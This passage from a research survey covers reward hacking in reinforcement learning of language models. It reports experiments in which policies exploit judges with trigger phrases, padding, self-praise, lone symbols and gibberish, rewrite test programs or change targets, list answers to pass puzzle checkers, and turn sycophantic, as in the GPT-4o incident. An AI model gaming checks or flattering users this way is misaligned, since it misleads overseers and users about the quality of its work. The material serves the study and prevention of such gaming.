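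Six runs had a later exploit like this, and in each one the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Propensity therefore matters most early in training, and the false positive rate becomes more important once an exploit has spread. A pattern can also disappear before it would have an advantage. In run A of the table, the policy stopped writing promises of a proof before that point, and the claim of authority remained more common.

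### Why hard problems favour exploits

All the exploitation in these experiments happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems. One run in each pair used hard problems and the other used easy ones, which the model had solved five to seven times in eight. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems only. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems, even though the judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets.

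The difference lies in what an accepted exploit is worth. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

A = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

If the judge accepts one of eight responses, A = √6.125 ≈ 2.47. If it accepts six of the eight, A = √0.292 ≈ 0.54. These values are slightly lower than those from the earlier GRPO calculation because the formula uses the sample standard deviation. An exploit that is the only accepted response in its group therefore gets about 4.6 times as much reinforcement as one accepted along with five other responses.

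In the actual runs, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

An exploit's rejected attempts also affect whether training reinforces it. Suppose a judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. The pattern's average advantage is about +0.96 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all responses, but about −0.08 on easy problems, where it accepts about 64%. Training on the easy problems therefore slowly removes the pattern.

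Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would not remove this gap, because the advantages in the one-in-eight and six-in-eight examples would then be 0.88 and 0.25. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

A larger uncertainty is how far these results extend to other policies. Lyu and colleagues trained only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it exploited nothing in 300 steps in the three runs without seeded patterns. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. A larger model might discover patterns that are not among the 14.

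Policies find some exploits without such help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training on a judge's reward made the policy collapse in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance can determine whether a policy finds a flaw.

### Flaws that come with correct answers

The patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied never accompany real work, so they can spread only if the judge makes mistakes. Other features also appear in good answers. Egashira and colleagues studied these by making the checker accept any response that contained a chosen word or phrase.

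Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 64.3% accuracy when the trigger was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The policy usually put "Certainly" in front of otherwise sound working. Once nearly every response earned full reward, the policy had no differences in reward to learn from and stopped improving. With "python", it wrote imitation Python code and made up the output, and the checker reinforced this way of answering even though it produced wrong answers.

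To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, calculated with the true reward, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means these responses are better than average. The team trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, and the table gives four examples. A perfect checker leads to a true reward of about 0.9.

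| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The most harmful phrase was "reason step by", which was common and had a negative conditional advantage. The policy trained with it ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less common and faded because correct answers rarely included it. "Add the first" was just as uncommon, but it spread along with the correct answers that contained it. Exposure measured at the start could therefore understate the risk from a pattern that often appears in correct answers.

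A trigger also has to produce reward reliably before a policy will exploit it. When the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. This is probably because correct answers were always rewarded, so writing "python" became less rewarding than answering the question as accuracy improved. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training slowed substantially, and the Qwen model's accuracy began to collapse before recovering after about 100 steps.

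Lowering a verifier's error rate can make the trained policy less accurate. In another test, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then limited this tolerance to one side, which removed half of the wrong answers it would accept. The policy's final accuracy was worse, apparently because it learned to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

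Policies can more easily learn to avoid wrong rejections. When a verifier rejected every answer written in English, one Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten also prevented most of the damage from triggers that had caused a plateau, but "python" still caused a collapse unless the perfect checker scored every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

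### Biases in rubric judges

Rubric judges can have similar biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases to see when a policy began to exploit them. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on either health questions or instruction-following tasks.

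The odds ratio in the table shows whether the feature appeared more often in good responses (above 1) or in bad ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
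| Instructions | A specific format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Features linked to good responses generally spread sooner, which fits the results for "add the first". But the odds ratio can't fully explain the timing, because the policy took more than three times as long to exploit the format bonus as the bonus for specific words on health questions, although their odds ratios are close. The policy never exploited the bonuses for blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks and for the required format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced these features.

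Difficulty also affects how fast an exploit spreads. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the start of exploitation. The exception was the run with the format bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded only 66% of the time with the format, compared with at least 95% for the others.

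Exploits that a policy finds late can still do serious damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

### Exploits inherited from training data

A policy may have learned an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine a set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The models could edit both the file containing the problem and the program that tested the solution. The reward depended on passing the test, so a model could earn it by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test. The verifier was an ordinary program, not a learned one, but the experiment shows that a policy's tendency to cheat can arise before reinforcement learning.

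Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, cheated. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as is common practice, but this can't remove cheating solutions because they pass too.

A few bad examples before reinforcement learning can be enough to make some models cheat often during it, but not all. Of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of their outputs at peak. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B almost never did.

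Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Three small models all started cheating later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. This matches the effect of exposure on timing, since a policy that cheats more often at the start gets rewarded for it sooner.

The examples may also determine which flaw a policy exploits. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without these examples, always changed the target. The models differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

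### Testing before training

Fuzzing is a standard way to find software bugs by feeding a program many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to rule-based verifiers. For each task, Ray wrote a checker with deliberate bugs and a stricter version, generated flawed answers, and looked for those that only the buggy checker accepted.

The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong commands to software tools and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary verifiers, because Ray designed both the bugs and the answers that exploit them. A test of math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, is more informative. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number but didn't clearly give it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug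 depends on how strictly the task defines a final answer.

Fuzzing can also make a verifier look safer than it is. Another open-source tool accepted none of 80 flawed commands, but only because it couldn't process any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting a verifier's error rate together with the number of inputs it could process.

A learned judge usually has no strict version to compare it with, so *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests judges by rewriting answers according to fixed rules. The judge has made a mistake if it rejects a rewrite that keeps the meaning of a correct answer or accepts one that changes it. No person or stronger model has to check the verdicts, but the method can find only errors that its rewriting rules trigger.

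Neither test measures how often a policy would write the flawed answers. Lyu and colleagues measure this by sampling 4,000 responses from the policy, about 5% of the number generated in one of their training runs. If a pattern doesn't appear in any of them, its exposure is almost certainly below 0.2, far under the 1.92 threshold. Fuzzing could identify patterns to look for, and sampling could then show which to fix first.

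Tests of a verifier done before training can go out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers therefore need to keep testing the verifier during training.

### Testing during training

The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checks whether a judge's score depends more on an output's format than on its content. It creates five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. It creates five more that paraphrase the content or extract the main points but keep the format. It then computes

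G = (score lost by changing the format) / (score lost by changing the format + score lost by changing the content)

and flags the output if G exceeds a threshold, which was 0.6 in their experiments. A good summary that loses 0.08 points when its format changes and 0.15 when its content changes has a G of about 0.35, so it passes. One of their examples of gaming lost 0.31 points when the format changed but gained 0.12 when the content did. This gives a G of about 1.6, although Akter and colleagues describe G as lying between 0 and 1. The paraphrases are also an odd test of content, since a good paraphrase should preserve quality.

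The full system combines this test with two other detectors, one that tracks how well the judge's scores agree with human ratings and one that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 human-labelled examples and reported that 74.2% of its alarms were correct and that it caught 78.6% of gaming, but these figures match their best single combination of task and judge. Elsewhere they give 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, which is closer to the average across combinations. The system wrongly flagged 6.2% of honest outputs.

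The stress test alone misses most exploits that don't depend on format. It caught 14% of confident false statements, 12% of cases where the model simply agreed with the user, and 18% of invented citations. Tracking agreement with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of these. In the reported training runs, this detector gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

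Wang and colleagues instead used a language model to search the training logs for exploits. The model was given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not which feature earned the bonus. By comparing responses from early and late in training, it found the exploit in all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average and by 82 at worst. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six exploits, since a response with some self-praise may look normal unless it is compared with earlier responses, where self-praise was rare. Each run contained only one planted bias, so the experiment did not test whether the model could separate several exploits at once.

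## When the metric measures the wrong thing

Most of the exploits described so far worked because a verifier accepted something it should have rejected. A policy can also game a verifier that makes no mistakes if the metric rewards the wrong property or leaves out part of what people want.

The simple rubric formula given earlier adds up the weights of the criteria that a response meets. A fuller version also covers criteria that describe faults, which have negative weights:

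R = [ Σ(w>0) w·g + Σ(w<0) |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ|w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 otherwise. A response earns credit for each desired feature it has and each fault it avoids, and the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
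|---|---|---|---|
| Advises rest and elevation | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists three signs of a broken bone | 3 | No | Yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 | (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8 |

The long answer scores higher despite its false claim, even though the judge has marked every criterion correctly. More false claims wouldn't lower its score, because the judge marks the third criterion only once, and neither would padding, because no criterion mentions length. Doubling the penalty to 4 would put the short answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.67, but extra errors and padding would still not be penalized.

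### Separating bad verdicts from bad rubrics

When a policy's rubric score rises without any real improvement, the problem could be the judge or the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these causes apart in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both runs used the same questions, rubrics, grading instructions and training settings.

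Mahmoud and colleagues used three newer models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as a reference panel for two comparisons. First, the panel applied the same rubrics and instructions to the same responses as the training judge, so any disagreement must come from the judge models and may be a verifier failure. Second, the panel compared responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. If the same models reverse their preference when the rubric is removed, the rubric may omit something important.

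Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, compared with 92.1% in both subjects for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were crediting criteria that the panel rejected, which happened in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts.

### How errors grew under the weaker judge

To see what training was reinforcing, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at new credits. These are criteria that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted 25 steps earlier. They defined

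exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If a policy gains ten new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as an error only if every panel model rejects it, so the measure is conservative.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weaker judge's errors therefore made up a growing share of what the policy learned, as happens when a policy finds false positives it can exploit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weaker judge, showed a similar rise of about 25 points.

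The policy improved at first. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's rubric score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. On the separate HealthBench test, this policy rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 0.316 by that step.

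The panel is an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues tested all the judges on responses that medical and science experts had marked, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. It was about as close to the experts as the panel was, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. The gap between the two training judges is better supported, because GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. However, each run used a single random seed.

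### Three ways of misreading a criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence that left out the subject matter, then sorted the explanations into three groups.

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The judge accepts a response that recommends ice but not the bandage.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The response says to "treat the swelling", and the judge assumes that this means ice and a bandage.
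- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related treatment, such as a heat pack, or any advice on the same topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the subtypes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models. The most common subtype, at 32.9% of all cases, was overlooking one of several required elements, even though the judges had explicit instructions to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

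### A warning signal that needs no judge

Running three expensive models at every checkpoint is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each question, and measured how likely the policy was to write those responses with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

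If the average log-probability is −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. This is a useful target because the policy can already follow a rubric it can see. According to the panel, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when they were in its prompt and 0.25 when they weren't.

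In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Moya and colleagues' proof still applies, because this calculation doesn't check whether a response is true. The gap is useful only to the extent that the policy interprets the rubric correctly.

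The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the responses got worse by other standards.

### A stronger judge with the same rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's responses to 500 medical questions with those of the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. When a panel of three models judged the responses with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the trained policy won with the rubric but lost without it.

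The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, much like the long answer about the sprained ankle.

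A stronger training judge reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even the best policy, trained on science questions with the stronger judge, beat the untrained model in only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

The comparison with and without the rubric used the same responses and panel, but it changed the judges' instructions in other ways. The rubric-free prompt listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims. It also told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they form a second metric that favours short answers. No doctors compared the responses.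 The reversal is therefore strong evidence that the rubrics left out accuracy and brevity, but weaker evidence that patients would prefer the untrained model.

The same policy's score rose on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. When the panel rated the HealthBench responses without a rubric, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects to HealthBench's better balance between desired features and faults. That balance can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free rating, because HealthBench's criteria weren't used in training or in those ratings. The questions themselves may have given the policy less opportunity to pad its answers.

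### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics to find out why the responses grew. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable because it is far easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be wrong.

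After training, responses met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about errors and faults, down from 51.6%. Because presence criteria carry more weight, the first change added about 13.4 points to the total score, while the second removed about 0.2. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and adding one requires no knowledge of the illness.

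Among responses to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many criteria they met. This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims, though this is only a correlation.

Changing the weights might not be enough. If the two kinds of criteria had equal weight, the trained policy's score would still have risen by about 6.5 points, because the criteria about faults barely reflected the decline that the panel saw. A policy trained with equal weights would behave differently, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train one. They suggest doing so in future work, along with adding criteria for specific faults and updating the rubrics during training.

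An incomplete rubric doesn't always do serious harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, incomplete rubrics weakened performance gradually, while rubrics with negated criteria reduced the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

### Measuring the true reward exactly

Mahmoud and colleagues had to rely on other models to decide which responses were better. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing a task for which a program can compute the true reward. The policy model had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case had ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. These features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could check them all.

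The program finds every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set. For example, if the rules block guests from sending passwords, then being a guest and sending a password are together a minimal sufficient reason for the block, provided neither is enough alone.

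The true reward combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason's features that the explanation cites, using whichever reason gives the highest value. The program also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made a series of worse verifiers, changing one part of the calculation each time. One of these, the sufficiency proxy, measures only how well the cited features determine the decision. In one case from late in training, three features determined the decision and the policy cited eight. If the three are among the eight, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.55. The sufficiency proxy would give the same explanation a full score because unnecessary features never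 lower it.

Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting ties as half an error. They then trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps. Every run used the same fine-tuned starting model and training recipe, and the exact program recorded the true reward alongside the proxy. The table shows some of the results on 96 cases from rule sets the policy had not seen. The true reward before training was 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two random seeds.

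| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, ignoring precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
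| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became shorter, so a length limit would not have prevented this padding. Under the exact reward, the policy ended up citing fewer than four features on average. The recall-only verifier, which also ignores precision, led to padding too.

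The last row of the table helps separate the effect of the judge from that of the metric. A language model replaced the program that identified which features an explanation cited, but the scoring formula stayed the same. The policy finished at 0.865, close to the average of 0.871 with the exact program. An imperfect judge did no measurable harm when the metric was sound, while a program that calculated a poor metric without error made the policy worse. This is a single run with one judge on a narrow task, and the results with noisy verifiers show that a sound metric can also fail if the readings are bad enough.

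Selection error alone does not predict the damage. The verifier that checked only the stated decision had the highest selection error, but nearly every output earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that update the policy

where damage is the true reward lost relative to training with the exact program. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which give explanations more than their true reward on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which give less. An optimistic verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to adopt, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

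### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software, two base models and several training settings. Training with the sufficiency proxy lowered true reward in all ten new runs, but by less than in the original experiment. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original, and seven of the ten were more than two standard errors above zero.

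The values of β did not carry over either, falling to 0.565 for optimistic verifiers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage, by a ratio of 3.2 instead of 2.3, but the uncertainty interval for the new ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The formula is therefore better for ranking verifiers than for forecasting how much quality a training run will lose.

The team tested several explanations for the smaller losses, including the number of trainable weights, their numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for the difference. The starting model mattered in one case. When the team gave Phi-3.5-mini more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, its initial true reward rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the loss from gaming rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A policy may need some competence at a task before it can exploit the verifier.

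Arunkumar and colleagues also collected 14 real sets of access rules and held out five. Training on the other nine produced no clear damage. Most decisions depended on only one or two features, and the task was so easy that even the run with the exact reward skipped 85 of its 150 updates.

A separate test on real rules showed a weakness in F1 itself. The policy that had learned to pad its explanations on the artificial rules kept padding them, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. It still had the highest F1 of any model tested, at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the policies trained with the exact reward. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Even so, F1 had exposed the padding on the artificial rules but failed to do so on the real ones, although a program computed it exactly in both cases.

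### Changing what a checker tests

Rule-based checkers can have the same problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a general rule that explains the difference. A valid rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tested whether the model's answer sorted the trains in the puzzle correctly.

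A model can pass this test by listing the answers. "Train 0 goes east" sorts the trains correctly if train 0 is the only eastbound one, but it isn't a general rule. As programmed, the checker tested only whether the labels were right.

Helff and colleagues then made a second checker that gave every train and car a new name before applying the answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps on the same puzzles and with the same training settings, but used a different checker for each.

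When the original checker supplied the reward, the policy's scores on the two tests rose together until about step 250. The score on the original test then kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the second checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that changing what the checker tests can remove an exploit, although it comes from one pair of runs and one kind of puzzle.

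Some existing models used the same shortcut. GPT-5-nano listed answers in 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5-mini never did so at its lowest reasoning setting, but did in 32 of 1,000 puzzles at the medium setting and 83 at the highest. Models that Helff and colleagues believed were trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, never used the shortcut. OpenAI's models may differ in many other ways, so this comparison is much less controlled than the training experiment. The Olmo family allows a closer comparison, because Olmo 3.1 had the same set-up as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 but more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 never listed answers, while Olmo 3.1 did so 13 times.

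The renaming test closes only one loophole. A model could fully describe each eastbound train by the colours and other properties of its cars, and this answer would still work after the names changed. But it would be no more useful than a list of names for predicting where a new train will go. To rule it out, the checker would have to test answers on new trains or penalise long rules.

Even a mathematical proof checker such as Lean depends on someone choosing the right statement to prove. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found 4,833 possible flaws, including statements that were trivially true and others that could not be proved.

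### When users reward flattery

A misleading metric has also affected ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

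OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. A thumbs-up may accurately record that someone liked a response, but not whether the response was honest or whether following its advice turned out well.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations missed the problem and some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in trials with users. Those trials were a poor check on the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time.

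The case is less conclusive than the experiments because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. The company's early assessment, which Willison (2025) reproduces, was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the user ratings differed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which is harder to measure than a click but closer to what it wanted the model to provide.

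## How the choice of judge model affects gaming

A more accurate judge may be harder to game because it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this, since the share of errors in what the policy learned grew only under the weaker judge. But a judge can also become easier to game as it becomes more accurate.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

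In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first measured how well existing verifiers grade mathematics answers. They collected 8,000 model responses and had GPT-4o decide whether each matched the reference answer. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 responses.

Three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, meaning that nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged 86% to 93%, depending on the checker, and was only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, so wrong rejections could become more common as a policy improves.

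To recover these lost answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in verification, reviews only those it rejects. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the hybrid, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rule-based checker alone and 41.0 before training. The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time.

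They then tried to improve the reviewer by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples in which its verdict agreed with GPT-4o's. On the difficult answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. However, the more accurate reviewer did worse when used to train the policy. After about 450 steps the training reward jumped, while the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone. On science questions it finished at 35.9, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4, while training with the rule-based checker brought the same model to 41.4.

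Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. The table gives the precision and recall of four verifiers on the difficult answers, and the share of three kinds of fake answer that each accepted.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Confident opening | Lone symbol | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B reviewer | 68% | 49% | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
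| Fine-tuned 1.5B reviewer | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 90% | 86% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify (3B) | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These acceptance rates don't fully explain why the policy gamed the fine-tuned reviewer and not the original. Fine-tuning made the reviewer more likely to accept a lone symbol but half as likely to accept gibberish, and the policy still exploited it with gibberish. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original reviewer, but the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned one. Exposure may be a better explanation, because it also depends on how often a policy writes a pattern.

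The prompts may also have mattered. In the accuracy tests, the original reviewer's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, but the fine-tuned reviewer's prompt did not. If Huang and colleagues kept those prompts for training, part of the difference is due to the prompts rather than the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a verifier does not always lead to this result. General-verifier, a model other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers, produced better policies than the rule-based checker on both mathematics datasets and the science questions.

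### Generative and discriminative verifiers

The first three verifiers in the table are generative, meaning they write out reasoning before giving a verdict. The discriminative verifier xVerify gives its verdict directly. When Huang and colleagues used xVerify as the reviewer in a hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward according to GPT-4o throughout the run. The final policy scored 21.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, slightly above the 20.4% reached with the original reviewer.

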